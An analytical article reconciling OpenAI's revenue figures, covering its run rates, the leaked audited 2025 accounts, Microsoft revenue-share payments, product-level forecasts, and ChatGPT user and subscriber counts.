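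Gross counting would change the revenue mix as well as the total. In February 2026, enterprise revenue was 40% of a $25 billion run rate, or $10 billion. Adding Albergotti's $8 billion raises it to $18 billion of a $33 billion total, or 55%. By that measure, businesses were already spending more on OpenAI's models than consumers were, months before Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. The net figures are right for dividing up what OpenAI earned, but they greatly understate how much businesses use the API.

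The run rate may not include even the 20% cut of Azure sales. The June 2025 figure excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft, which might include that cut. Albergotti's source spoke of replacing net revenue with gross revenue in the run rate, which suggests that the run rate included the cut by April 2026. The Information's account of the 20% refers to OpenAI's financial statements, where the money counts as revenue whether or not the company includes it in ARR. Altman's "our API business" could mean direct sales alone or direct sales plus the Azure cut. Any part of his $1 billion that came from Azure would represent five times as much customer spending.

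## The audited accounts for 2025

OpenAI's audited accounts are the best evidence of what it earned over all of 2025, since Friar and Altman described how fast it was selling at particular moments. Zitron obtained the accounts from a source and reported in June 2026, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, that recognized revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in 2024. An outside accounting firm examined the books, so these totals deserve more weight than a run rate, which OpenAI calculates by its own method.

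### How reliable the leak is

Zitron viewed the documents and shared the numbers with the Financial Times. The newspaper reported in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* that people familiar with the matter had confirmed the numbers, but it didn't name those people or explain how they knew. Zitron listed the main figures in his newsletter but didn't reproduce the documents. OpenAI declined to comment. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that the company had never released audited accounts to the public, so there was no official version to compare the documents with.

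Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgement because she hadn't seen the documents herself, and expected a stock market listing to bring the final versions. Her caution is fair, but there are good reasons to believe the revenue figure. Zitron had argued for months that OpenAI couldn't have earned $13 billion in 2025, so he had no motive to invent a number that proved him wrong. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in January and revised in March, had also used a full-year figure of about $13.1 billion.

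The 2024 total matches older reporting too. Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* summarises a report that OpenAI told shareholders its revenue was about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, 16% more than in all of 2024. Dividing $4.3 billion by 1.16 gives $3.7 billion, the audited figure. The headline is misleading because the 16% compares six months with twelve. Revenue had roughly tripled from the first half of 2024.

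Press reports disagree about whether $13 billion in revenue beat OpenAI's target. Tolomia, citing The Next Web, writes that it beat an internal target of $10 billion, but according to Reuters the target was already $13 billion before the year ended. OpenAI probably raised its target as sales grew, in which case revenue easily beat the original target but only just met the revised one.

Much of the coverage was about OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that roughly $30 billion of it came from an accounting charge, recorded because OpenAI's investors' rights had become more valuable. That charge does not affect the revenue figure.

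### Reconciling $13 billion with $20 billion

Ordinary growth explains nearly all of the difference between OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 and the $20 billion in annualized revenue it had previously claimed for that year. Gizmodo noticed the difference and suggested that "funky business math" might explain it.

Friar's ARR of $6 billion for 2024 is equivalent to $0.5 billion a month. The run rate of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 is equivalent to $1.78 billion a month. Suppose that monthly revenue grew at a constant rate between those two points:

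1. Over the twelve months, revenue grew by a factor of 1.78 ÷ 0.5, or about 3.57.
2. The twelfth root of 3.57 is about 1.112, so revenue grew by about 11% a month.
3. January's revenue was therefore 0.5 × 1.112, or $0.56 billion. February's was $0.62 billion, June's was $0.94 billion, and so on up to $1.78 billion in December.
4. The first six months add up to $4.4 billion and all twelve to $12.8 billion.

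The total is within about 2% of the audited $13.07 billion. The same path is also close to the figures news outlets have reported for parts of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, triple the figure a year earlier, which implies $1.9 billion for the first quarter of 2025.

| Period in 2025 | Revenue with constant growth | Reported or implied revenue |
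|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| First half | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Third quarter | $3.5 billion | A little over $3.3 billion |
| Full year | $12.8 billion | $13.07 billion |

On this path, monthly revenue passes $1 billion in July, the same month that Sevilla and colleagues say OpenAI first earned that much. They used the same constant-growth assumption for the second half of the year and estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between 7 August and 11 December. This path gives $5.9 billion for those dates.

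So the two headline figures are compatible, and comparing them gives no reason to think OpenAI inflated its run rate. If revenue followed this path, December brought in about 14% of the year's total.

The result depends somewhat on the starting point. Daily Sabah's run rate of $5.5 billion for December 2024 gives $12.4 billion for the year and $4.2 billion for the first half. The Financial Times reports a higher end point of $2 billion a month by the end of 2025. Growth from $0.5 billion to $2 billion a month would have brought in $13.7 billion for the year, so the audited total is between the two annual estimates.

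The monthly figure of $2 billion is rounded and may describe a slightly later month, since it equals $24 billion a year and OpenAI's run rate reached $25 billion in February 2026. The Financial Times pairs it with OpenAI's low figure for the end of 2024, $1 billion a quarter, but constant growth between the two figures would give only $3.5 billion for the first half of 2025.

The calculation also works for 2024. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate reached $2 billion in December 2023. Constant growth to $5.5 billion a year later gives revenue of $3.6 billion for 2024, compared with $3.7 billion in the accounts. It also gives about $1.3 billion for the last quarter. Friar's $2 billion for 2023 was therefore probably right, even though The Information's figures had implied $1.7 billion.

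The fourth quarter of 2025 fits the constant-growth path less well. Subtracting the first half and the third quarter from the audited total leaves $5.3 billion to $5.5 billion, compared with $4.8 billion on that path. That averages about $1.8 billion a month, as much as the run rate implies for December alone. December's sales may have been closer to the Financial Times' $2 billion, or the accounts may include revenue that the run rate leaves out, such as the licensing income and one-time deals that OpenAI excluded in June 2025. An extra $500 million would close most of the gap.

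Recognized revenue and run rate are easy to confuse. In autumn 2025, Altman said revenue was "well more" than the $13 billion a year that the press had reported, and that the run rate would end the year above $20 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft*. "Well more" was wrong as a forecast of recognized revenue, because the audited total was only half a percent above $13 billion. It was right if he meant the run rate, which was about $17 billion in October, assuming constant growth.

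### What SoftBank and Microsoft paid for

The accounts also contain a little information about customers. In 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, according to Zitron. Both companies own stakes in OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that together they provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

The 9% assumes OpenAI recognized all the money as revenue in 2025, but Zitron writes only that the two companies "paid" OpenAI. If SoftBank paid in advance for services in 2026, some of the $867 million would be 2026 revenue and the 9% would be too high.

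Zitron doesn't say what either payment was for. In February 2025, SoftBank Group (2025) announced that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies. The money would cover existing tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise and a new system called Cristal intelligence, which would connect OpenAI's models to a company's own data and software. Most of SoftBank's $867 million was probably the first instalment of that spending, which would make it a mixture of business seats and customised services.

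If so, SoftBank spent less than a third of what it had promised to spend in a year. The rollout may have started slowly. A joint venture to sell the customised system (by then spelled "Crystal intelligence") to other Japanese companies launched only on 5 November (SoftBank Group, 2025). The venture had less than two months to make purchases in 2025, so it probably accounts for little of the $867 million.

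SoftBank's payment was a small share of OpenAI's total revenue but a large share of its enterprise revenue. Friar's percentages imply that enterprise customers brought in $4.2 billion to $4.8 billion over the year, or 32% to 37% of the total. If that includes the whole $867 million, SoftBank accounted for about a fifth of enterprise revenue, and without it the enterprise share would have been about five percentage points lower. Friar's figures may therefore overstate how widely businesses had adopted OpenAI's products, since a good part of the enterprise revenue came from one of the company's largest investors.

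The $303 million from Microsoft is harder to explain. The most obvious possible source is OpenAI's 20% share of what customers pay for its models through Azure. Microsoft also passes on about 20% of the revenue from its search engine, Bing, according to a source quoted by TechCrunch. If all $303 million came from these revenue shares, Microsoft's sales from the two services were only about $1.5 billion in 2025.

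The $303 million seems too low. By Albergotti's figures, Azure sales of OpenAI's models were running at about $850 million a year in mid-2024 and up to $10 billion a year by early 2026. If sales grew steadily between those dates, OpenAI's 20% share for 2025 would have been roughly $700 million to $800 million, before counting Bing. Either most of the growth came later, or the estimates for 2026 are too high, or the $303 million is only part of what Microsoft owed.

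The uncertainty affects the product split because most revenue from Azure belongs with the API. Revenue from Azure would be about 2% of OpenAI's revenue for the year at $303 million, and about 6% at $800 million.

### Revenue inferred from payments to Microsoft

In November 2025, seven months before he published the audited figures, Zitron used other leaked documents to report how much OpenAI had paid Microsoft under their revenue-sharing agreement. The payments were $206.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, $248.3 million in the second and $411.1 million in the third, or $865.8 million in total. If Microsoft's share was 20%, as reported, OpenAI's revenue for the nine months was $4.33 billion.

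OpenAI had already told shareholders that it earned about that much in the first six months. Later reporting puts revenue for the nine months at about $7.7 billion.

| Period | Microsoft received | Revenue implied at 20% | Reported revenue | Implied as a share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion | 67% |
| First half of 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion | 53% |
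| First nine months of 2025 | $865.8 million | $4.33 billion | About $7.7 billion | 56% |

Late payment can't explain the difference. Zitron added a note that the documents use accrual accounting, which records each amount in the quarter OpenAI came to owe it, regardless of when it paid.

The main reason appears to be that the payments were net. Microsoft subtracts what it owes OpenAI for Azure and Bing before recording its share, a source told TechCrunch. For example, if OpenAI earns $1,000 from its own customers and owes Microsoft 20%, it owes $200. If Microsoft also sells $300 of OpenAI's models through Azure and owes OpenAI 20%, it owes $60, so the net payment is $140. Dividing $140 by 0.2 suggests that OpenAI's revenue was $700, but it was $1,060, including the $60 from Microsoft.

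In general, write *D* for OpenAI's revenue from its own customers and *M* for what Microsoft owes it. If OpenAI pays no share on the money it gets from Microsoft, then:

- Net payment = 0.2*D* − *M*
- Revenue implied by the net payment = (0.2*D* − *M*) ÷ 0.2 = *D* − 5*M*
- Actual revenue = *D* + *M*

The implied figure is therefore too low by 6*M*, or six dollars for every dollar that Microsoft owes OpenAI. Even a modest amount from Azure and Bing makes the estimate much too low, which is why the $4.33 billion was only a minimum.

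This explanation fits the 2024 figures well. The gap between implied and actual revenue was $1.23 billion, and a sixth of that is about $205 million. OpenAI's share of Azure sales was running at $170 million a year in mid-2024 and was presumably growing. Bing would have added some more.

For the first nine months of 2025 the gap was about $3.4 billion, so Microsoft would have owed OpenAI about $560 million. Steady growth in Azure sales would have produced $400 million to $500 million of that, and Bing could have supplied the rest. But the audited accounts show only $303 million for the whole year. Even if Microsoft had owed all of that by September, it would explain only $1.8 billion of the gap.

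Perhaps the $303 million leaves out money that Microsoft paid by deducting it from OpenAI's bill. That would also explain why the figure looks too small next to the Azure estimates. Alternatively, OpenAI may not owe Microsoft a share of all its revenue, or the rate may be lower than 20%. TechCrunch notes that neither company has publicly confirmed the rate.

### Criticism of Zitron's revenue claims

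Zitron qualified most of his revenue figures with "at least" and listed income from Azure and Bing among the possible omissions. But he then drew conclusions that made sense only if these minimums were close to the actual figures. He couldn't see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion by the end of the year, and he suggested that a creative definition of annualized revenue might account for the mismatch. That couldn't explain the mismatch in the first half of 2025, because the $4.3 billion was revenue for the period, not a run rate.

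Zitron's estimate had been much closer shortly before, until the new documents led him to change it. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, he started from the reported $4.3 billion for the first half, assumed about $1 billion a month after that, and estimated revenue of around $8 billion by the end of September.

Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025) called Zitron's finding from the documents a tentative "bombshell" that, if valid, put large language models much further from economic viability than even optimists imagined. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* was more cautious, noting that nobody had officially confirmed the figures. It also described the revenue share as working in both directions.

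By April 2026 Zitron had dropped much of his earlier caution. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* quotes him as writing that OpenAI would have needed "$8 billion in a single quarter" to reach $13 billion for the year, and that other outlets' stories massively inflated its sales. The $8 billion comes from treating the $4.33 billion minimum for the first nine months as an estimate, which leaves $8.7 billion of the $13.07 billion total for the last quarter. The reported figures for the earlier quarters leave about $5.4 billion, slightly less than the $5.7 billion OpenAI earned in the first quarter of 2026.

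Pixel Envy, a technology blog, gives Zitron full credit for obtaining the accounts and criticises news outlets that failed to mention him. It also accuses him of having "conjured a whole fictional narrative out of misreading some numbers". This criticism is harsh, but it is right about revenue. TechCrunch had published the explanation about net payments in the same week as his November article, and The Information's figure for the first half came from OpenAI's disclosures to shareholders. Zitron had good reason to ask why the numbers differed, but much less reason to suspect, as he did in April, that OpenAI was misleading its investors.

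The low revenue figure also distorted the debate about costs. In November 2025 Zitron said on a podcast that OpenAI's cost of doing business was two or three times its revenue, counting only the cost of running its models. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* compares that claim with the audited accounts, in which the direct cost of providing OpenAI's services was $7.5 billion, or 57% of revenue. The two cost figures may cover different things, since companies can record some of their computing costs under research or marketing. Still, any cost looks almost 80% larger relative to revenue when it is divided by $4.33 billion instead of $7.7 billion.

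### The missing split by product

Zitron's report on the accounts does not give revenue by product, and no later report appears to do so. The accounts themselves may not include these figures, because American accounting rules require companies to divide their revenue into meaningful categories but let private companies leave out most of the amounts.

That exemption ends when a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The public will see the document only after the regulator has reviewed it, according to *OpenAI Files for IPO, One Week After Rival Anthropic* (Torres, 2026). OpenAI has since postponed the sale to 2027, according to *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026).

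A company of OpenAI's size normally has to include three years of audited results in its prospectus, so a prospectus published in 2027 should still cover 2025. It would have to show revenue by category and sales for each group of similar products. OpenAI would also have to disclose any customer that provided 10% or more of its revenue. SoftBank provided less than 7% in 2025, but companies must separately report significant dealings with major shareholders.

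Even then, the prospectus might not give separate totals for consumer subscriptions, business seats and the API, because companies have considerable freedom under the rules to choose their categories. If OpenAI reported "consumer" and "enterprise" revenue, investors could check Friar's percentages against audited figures, but business seats and the API would still be combined. If it reported "subscriptions" and "usage" instead, most API revenue would be separate from the rest, but Plus subscriptions would be combined with Enterprise seats.

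## Revenue by product in documents shown to investors

The only known breakdowns of OpenAI's 2025 revenue by product are two forecasts in company documents, which The Information reported in April and September 2025. OpenAI had shared the April figures with "some potential and current investors", according to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029*. The later report appeared on 5 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025).

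The table combines two forecasts reported by The Decoder. The early one is from *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, and the September one is from *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

| Line | Early 2025 forecast | September forecast | Share in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About $8 billion | About $10 billion | 77% |
| API | About $2 billion | About $2 billion | 15% |
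| Agents | About $3 billion | About $1 billion | 8% |
| Total | About $13 billion | About $13 billion | 100% |

These shares are approximate because the revenue figures are rounded. "About $2 billion" could mean $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, which would put the API's share between 12% and 19%. Similar rounding puts the share for agents between 4% and 12%. The ChatGPT figure is more precise because The Decoder's text puts it at "almost $10B". If that means $9.5 billion or more, ChatGPT's share was between 73% and 77%. Calcalist's *OpenAI eyes $13B in revenue this year, $174B by 2030* gives ChatGPT 61.5% in the early forecast, but that is $8 billion divided by $13 billion, so it is approximate too.

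The ChatGPT line almost certainly includes business seats, since neither forecast has another line where they would fit. The 77% therefore covers both consumers and businesses, and the consumer share was lower. Neither forecast included any 2025 revenue from free users.

### The "agents" line

OpenAI's example of an agent at the time was Operator, a tool that carried out tasks for its user. The company reportedly planned to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month for some agents. To earn $3 billion in a full year, it would have had to sell 125,000 agents at the lowest price or 12,500 at the highest. The Decoder counted agents among products that did not yet exist, so selling that many was ambitious.

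SoftBank's spending might explain the agents figure. SoftBank had promised to spend $3 billion a year, exactly the amount in the agents line, and The Decoder describes that promise as money for agents. The $867 million that SoftBank paid in 2025 is also close to the $1 billion that remained in the September forecast.

This is an inference, because no report names the customers OpenAI had in mind. SoftBank's announcement also covered ChatGPT Enterprise, which counts as ChatGPT revenue, and a deal announced in February was unlikely to bring in a full year's revenue by December. SoftBank was probably the largest customer OpenAI expected for its agents, but it may not have been the only one.

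Another possible reason the agents line shrank while ChatGPT grew is that some of the missing $2 billion moved to the ChatGPT line. OpenAI could build agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*, which cites The Information. If someone took out a $200 Pro subscription to use an agent, OpenAI would presumably count the money as ChatGPT revenue.

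ChatGPT's revenue growth was also accelerating faster than OpenAI had projected half a year before, The Information wrote in September. The longer-range figures suggest that this mattered more than any relabelling. Between the two forecasts, OpenAI added about $51 billion to ChatGPT's expected revenue for 2025 to 2029 and cut at most $26 billion from agents over roughly the same years. Relabelled agent revenue could therefore explain at most about half of the increase. For 2025 alone, the two changes are the same size, so the explanations can't be separated.

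### Cuts to the longer-range forecasts

In September OpenAI cut its API forecast by $5 billion over five years and its agent forecast by $26 billion, according to EMARKETER. The yearly figures in The Decoder's two tables divide the cuts differently between the two.

| Year | API, early forecast | API, September | Agents, early forecast | Agents, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
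| 2026 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 2027 | $12 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| 2028 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion | $15 billion |
| 2029 | $22 billion | $15 billion | $28 billion | $25 billion |
| Total | $61 billion | $45 billion | $65 billion | $51 billion |

By these figures, forecast revenue fell by $16 billion for the API and $14 billion for agents. The combined cut of $30 billion is close to EMARKETER's $31 billion, but the amounts for each product differ. EMARKETER's five years may run to 2030, which would help explain the difference for agents but not for the API. More likely, someone estimated many of the yearly amounts from a chart. Most of the September figures for 2028 onwards are multiples of $5 billion, and The Decoder gives the early forecast for agents in 2029 as $29 billion in its text but $28 billion in its table.

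This affects the 2025 figures too, because a $2 billion segment is hard to read accurately on a chart tall enough to show $200 billion of revenue in 2030. The Decoder's September article gives the 2025 figure for ChatGPT in its text, but the figures for the API and agents appear only in the table, so they are the least reliable numbers in that forecast.

EMARKETER took the cuts as a sign that the API and agents weren't meeting expectations. But the tables show no change in the API forecasts for years before 2027, and in early 2026 OpenAI expected $47.5 billion from the API in 2030, up from about $25 billion in the September forecast.

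### Comparing the forecasts with the outcome

The September forecast deserves more weight than the early one because OpenAI had seen more of the year's results by then. Its first-half revenue of $4.3 billion, which Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Made More Money in the First Six Months of the Year* also reports, was a third of the expected total. If revenue grew at a constant rate through the year, OpenAI had earned about $6.6 billion, or half the expected total, by the end of August. When it made the early forecast, it had at most the first quarter's results, about 15% of the year's revenue.

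If half of ChatGPT's planned $10 billion had already been earned and the remaining sales had come in 20% below plan, ChatGPT's revenue would still have been $9 billion. The same shortfall would have reduced API revenue by only $200 million, which is less than the possible rounding error in "about $2 billion". A late shortfall could reduce revenue from agents by a larger share, because a new product can earn most of its first year's revenue in the last few months.

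OpenAI predicted its total revenue closely. The September forecast of $13 billion was about $300 million higher than the one from early 2025, which must therefore have been about $12.7 billion. The audited total was $13.07 billion, so the early forecast was 3% too low. An accurate total is little evidence that the breakdown by product was accurate, because OpenAI changed the early breakdown by $2 billion in two places six months later.

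### Business revenue reported for 2025

OpenAI revised its forecasts again in early 2026, when it had results for all of 2025. The Information reported on the new documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, $100 million more than OpenAI had forecast, and "ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B" brought in $2 billion.

That $2 billion is the only actual 2025 result for a product that has become public, and it is better evidence than the forecasts because it was given after the year ended. It appears to mean revenue from business seats. According to Salis, the early 2026 forecast had separate categories for consumer ChatGPT, business and enterprise ChatGPT, the API (including sales through Azure), and new products such as hardware. Salis isn't a careful source, since it gives OpenAI's 2023 revenue as $18 billion when it was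 about $1 billion, but The Decoder describes much the same categories.

The two accounts give different amounts. For 2030, The Decoder reports $70 billion from business ChatGPT and $47.5 billion from the API, while Salis reports $78 billion and $40 billion. Both pairs add up to about $118 billion, so the difference is in how revenue is divided between business seats and the API. A similar confusion could affect the 2025 figure.

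If the documents' figures are accurate, business seats earned about 15% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, or between 11% and 19% allowing for rounding. Friar's percentages imply that enterprise customers paid $4.2 billion to $4.8 billion over the year. Subtracting $2 billion for seats leaves $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion for the API, slightly more than OpenAI forecast in September. Consumers would have paid the remaining $8.3 billion to $8.9 billion.

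The September forecast implies a similar consumer share. Subtracting $2 billion for seats from ChatGPT's $10 billion leaves $8 billion from consumers. The $1 billion for agents doesn't clearly fit any of the 2026 categories. If it came from individual subscribers, consumers paid $9 billion, or 69% of revenue. If it came from SoftBank and other companies, consumers paid $8 billion, or about 61%.

The $2 billion from business seats may include SoftBank's $867 million. If it does, a single investor provided more than 40% of that revenue. But OpenAI may have counted some of SoftBank's money in another category, such as the API.

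### The Financial Times' 70%

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was earning about $13 billion a year, 70% of it from people who pay for ChatGPT. Summaries of the article describe those people differently. *OpenAI earns $13 billion a year while planning a trillion-dollar AI future* (Çıtak, 2025) calls them "individuals paying $20 per month". TASS's *OpenAI's annual revenue is approximately $13 bln* attributes the 70% to users of ChatGPT, a group that could include employees whose companies pay for their seats.

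The 70% very probably excludes business seats. A month earlier, a senior OpenAI executive said at a Goldman Sachs conference that the business was "roughly split 70/30" between consumers and enterprise, according to Business Insider's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. The executive was presumably Friar, whom Yahoo Finance interviewed there on 9 September (*OpenAI CFO*, 2025).

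Other figures also suggest that the 70% excluded seats. If it had included seats worth about 15% of revenue, consumers would have accounted for only 55%. The consumer share was falling, so it should have been higher than the 60% Friar gave for the start of 2026. ChatGPT as a whole would also have accounted for only 70% of revenue, below the 73% to 77% in OpenAI's September forecast.

The Financial Times's figure and the executive's are not two independent measurements. The newspaper relied on people familiar with OpenAI's plans (opening text on OODA Loop's *OpenAI makes five-year business plan to meet $1tn spending pledges*), who may have repeated the company's own rounded figure. The "$20 per month" is also approximate, because some individuals paid $200 a month for Pro.

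The newspaper's $13 billion figure is probably a run rate from late summer, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $13 billion by August 2025. OpenAI forecast the same amount for the calendar year, so the two are easy to confuse. 70% of either is about $9.1 billion.

The September remark helps to date the shift towards enterprise. If the split was still 70/30 in early September, enterprise revenue was running at about $4 billion a year and had to double in under four months to reach $8.6 billion in December, while consumer revenue grew by about a third. Executives round their percentages, so the real change may have been more gradual. A late shift still favours the lower estimate of full-year enterprise revenue, $4.2 billion, and so an API figure close to $2.2 billion.

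### The 73–27 split

Another breakdown often repeated online attributes 73% of OpenAI's revenue to ChatGPT and 27% to the API. It most likely comes from a September 2024 New York Times article about OpenAI's financial documents, which Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, including $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from "other businesses using its technology". Dividing each part by the total gives 73% and 27%. Fortune (2024) repeated these amounts.

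The split is a forecast that OpenAI made about eight months into 2024, and it does not cover 2025.

Some people credit the split to the research firm FutureSearch, but its own estimate was different. In *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue*, dschwarz, Phillips and colleagues (2024) used public information to estimate OpenAI's annualized revenue by product in June 2024.

| Line | Estimated annualized revenue | Share |
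|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $1.9 billion | 56% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $714 million | 21% |
| API | $510 million | 15% |
| ChatGPT Team | $290 million | 8% |

That puts ChatGPT at 85% of revenue and the API at 15%. FutureSearch later admitted in *OpenAI's Financials* that it had greatly overestimated Team, which probably had about 100,000 subscribers instead of 900,000. Removing most of the Team revenue would raise the API's share by only about a percentage point.

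The 27% may not have been an API share. "Other businesses using its technology" could include companies that bought ChatGPT seats, in which case OpenAI was separating consumers from businesses. That would fit the consumer share of roughly 75% that Friar gave Bloomberg (2024) a month later. API revenue for 2024 was also only about $0.5 billion, or 14% of the total, in OpenAI's early 2025 documents. The September table shows about $1 billion, but it rounds to whole billions, so an amount slightly above $0.5 billion would fit both.

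Applying the 27% to 2025 would give $3.5 billion of API revenue, well above the $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion that the better evidence supports.

The 2024 figures also cast doubt on The Information's report that the API had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by March of that year. FutureSearch argues that the real figure was about $500 million. Although FutureSearch is judging its own work, OpenAI's documents support its argument, because an API earning $1 billion a year in March and still growing would have brought in far more than $0.5 billion over 2024.

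The lower figure removes much of the conflict with Friar's statement that businesses provided about 20% of revenue when she joined. At the midyear run rate of $3.4 billion, 20% is $680 million, enough to cover the API and a small amount for seats. With the lower figure, the minimum for the API after the increase Altman announced in January 2026 is about $1.5 billion a year instead of $2 billion.

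## Users, subscribers and business seats

In January 2026 Friar wrote that OpenAI's weekly and daily user figures "continue to produce all-time highs", but she gave no numbers. Counts of subscribers and business seats are a better guide to revenue than user totals, and multiplying them by list prices gives an estimate that doesn't rely on executives' percentages or leaked forecasts.

### Weekly users

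| Date | Weekly active users | Average gain per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | – |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | At least 50 million |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | About 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | About 50 million |
| Early February 2026 | 910 million | About 27 million |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 29 million |

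The February and October 2025 figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The March and August figures come from a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) quotes. The 910 million figure comes from Palazzolo and Drew's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, and the latest figure comes from Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

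These totals include business users as well as consumers. Turley's 700 million covered every version of ChatGPT, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*. Business seats were less than 1% of that total, so including them hardly affects the trend.

In the spring of 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, said Altman had told him backstage that the user base had doubled within weeks, according to Fortune (2025). That doesn't fit the weekly user counts. Doubling February's 400 million would have meant 800 million by April, but Turley's total four months later was only 700 million. Altman may have been talking about something other than weekly users.

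ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 8% a month between March and October 2025 and by about 3% a month between October and February. Friar's remark about all-time highs came in the slower period. It was almost certainly true, because a total that is still growing keeps reaching new highs even as its growth slows.

OpenAI missed its target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Palazzolo and Drew and to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Linear interpolation between the October and February counts gives a year-end total of about 880 million, 12% below the target. Even if ChatGPT had kept adding 50 million users a month, it would have ended the year with about 940 million.

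In February 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. Weekly users didn't grow that fast for long, if at all. Hwang of the South Korean outlet DigitalToday puts the total at about 920 million at the end of February, just 10 million more than several weeks earlier. At 10% a month, ChatGPT would have passed 1 billion weekly users in March, but it still hadn't by the middle of the year. Altman may have meant new subscribers or revenue, or he may have been extrapolating from one good week.

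Later announcements of "1 billion" use different measures. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT reached 1 billion *monthly* users in June 2026. In July, OpenAI announced 1 billion "active users", but that total included users of Codex and other OpenAI products, according to CTV News (2026).

User growth explains only part of OpenAI's revenue growth in late 2025. Between late July and the end of December, the run rate rose by 78%, from $12 billion to $21.4 billion, while weekly users rose by about a quarter. Revenue per weekly user rose from about $17 a year to about $24. A larger share of users were paying, and businesses were spending more, partly through the API, which ChatGPT's user totals don't cover.

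### Daily users

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count of ChatGPT's daily users for 2025. The closest figure is an internal goal from October 2025 to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites from the New York Times. Without a starting number, outsiders can't convert the 5% into a number of users. If October's level was already a record, growth of about 2% a month would have been enough to set another by the end of the year.

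People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 25 a week for each of the 700 million weekly users. It could mean 500 million daily users sending an average of five messages each, or 250 million sending ten. Neither user count would help much to estimate revenue, since subscribers pay a flat fee.

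### Paying subscribers

The published counts of paying users cover different plans, so they don't form a single series. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the number of weekly users at around the same time.

| Date | Paying users | Go included? | Business seats included? | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 15.5 million | Not yet on sale | No | About 4% |
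| July 2025 | About 35 million | Not yet on sale | No | 5% |
| End of 2025 (probably) | About 47 million | Yes | No | About 5% |
| February 2026 | More than 50 million | Presumably | No | At least 5.5% |
| December 2026 | More than 100 million | Presumably | Yes | At least 8% |

The percentages are slightly imprecise because a subscriber who doesn't open ChatGPT in a given week isn't counted as a weekly user.

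The January figure comes from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025). For the July count, ARY News cites Reuters and names only Plus and Pro. OpenAI expected the share of users who pay to reach 8.5% by 2030, when it hoped to have 2.6 billion weekly users.

The count for the end of 2025 comes from a forecast OpenAI made at the start of 2026. The company expected Go to grow about 36-fold to 112 million subscribers in 2026, while Plus fell 80% to about 9 million, according to The Information. *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (Zitron, 2026) gives the 2025 starting points as 44 million for Plus and 3 million for Go. Neither source specifies the month, but it is most likely December. A straight line from 35 million subscribers in July to 50 million in late February gives about 46 million at the end of the year, close to the combined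 47 million for Plus and Go.

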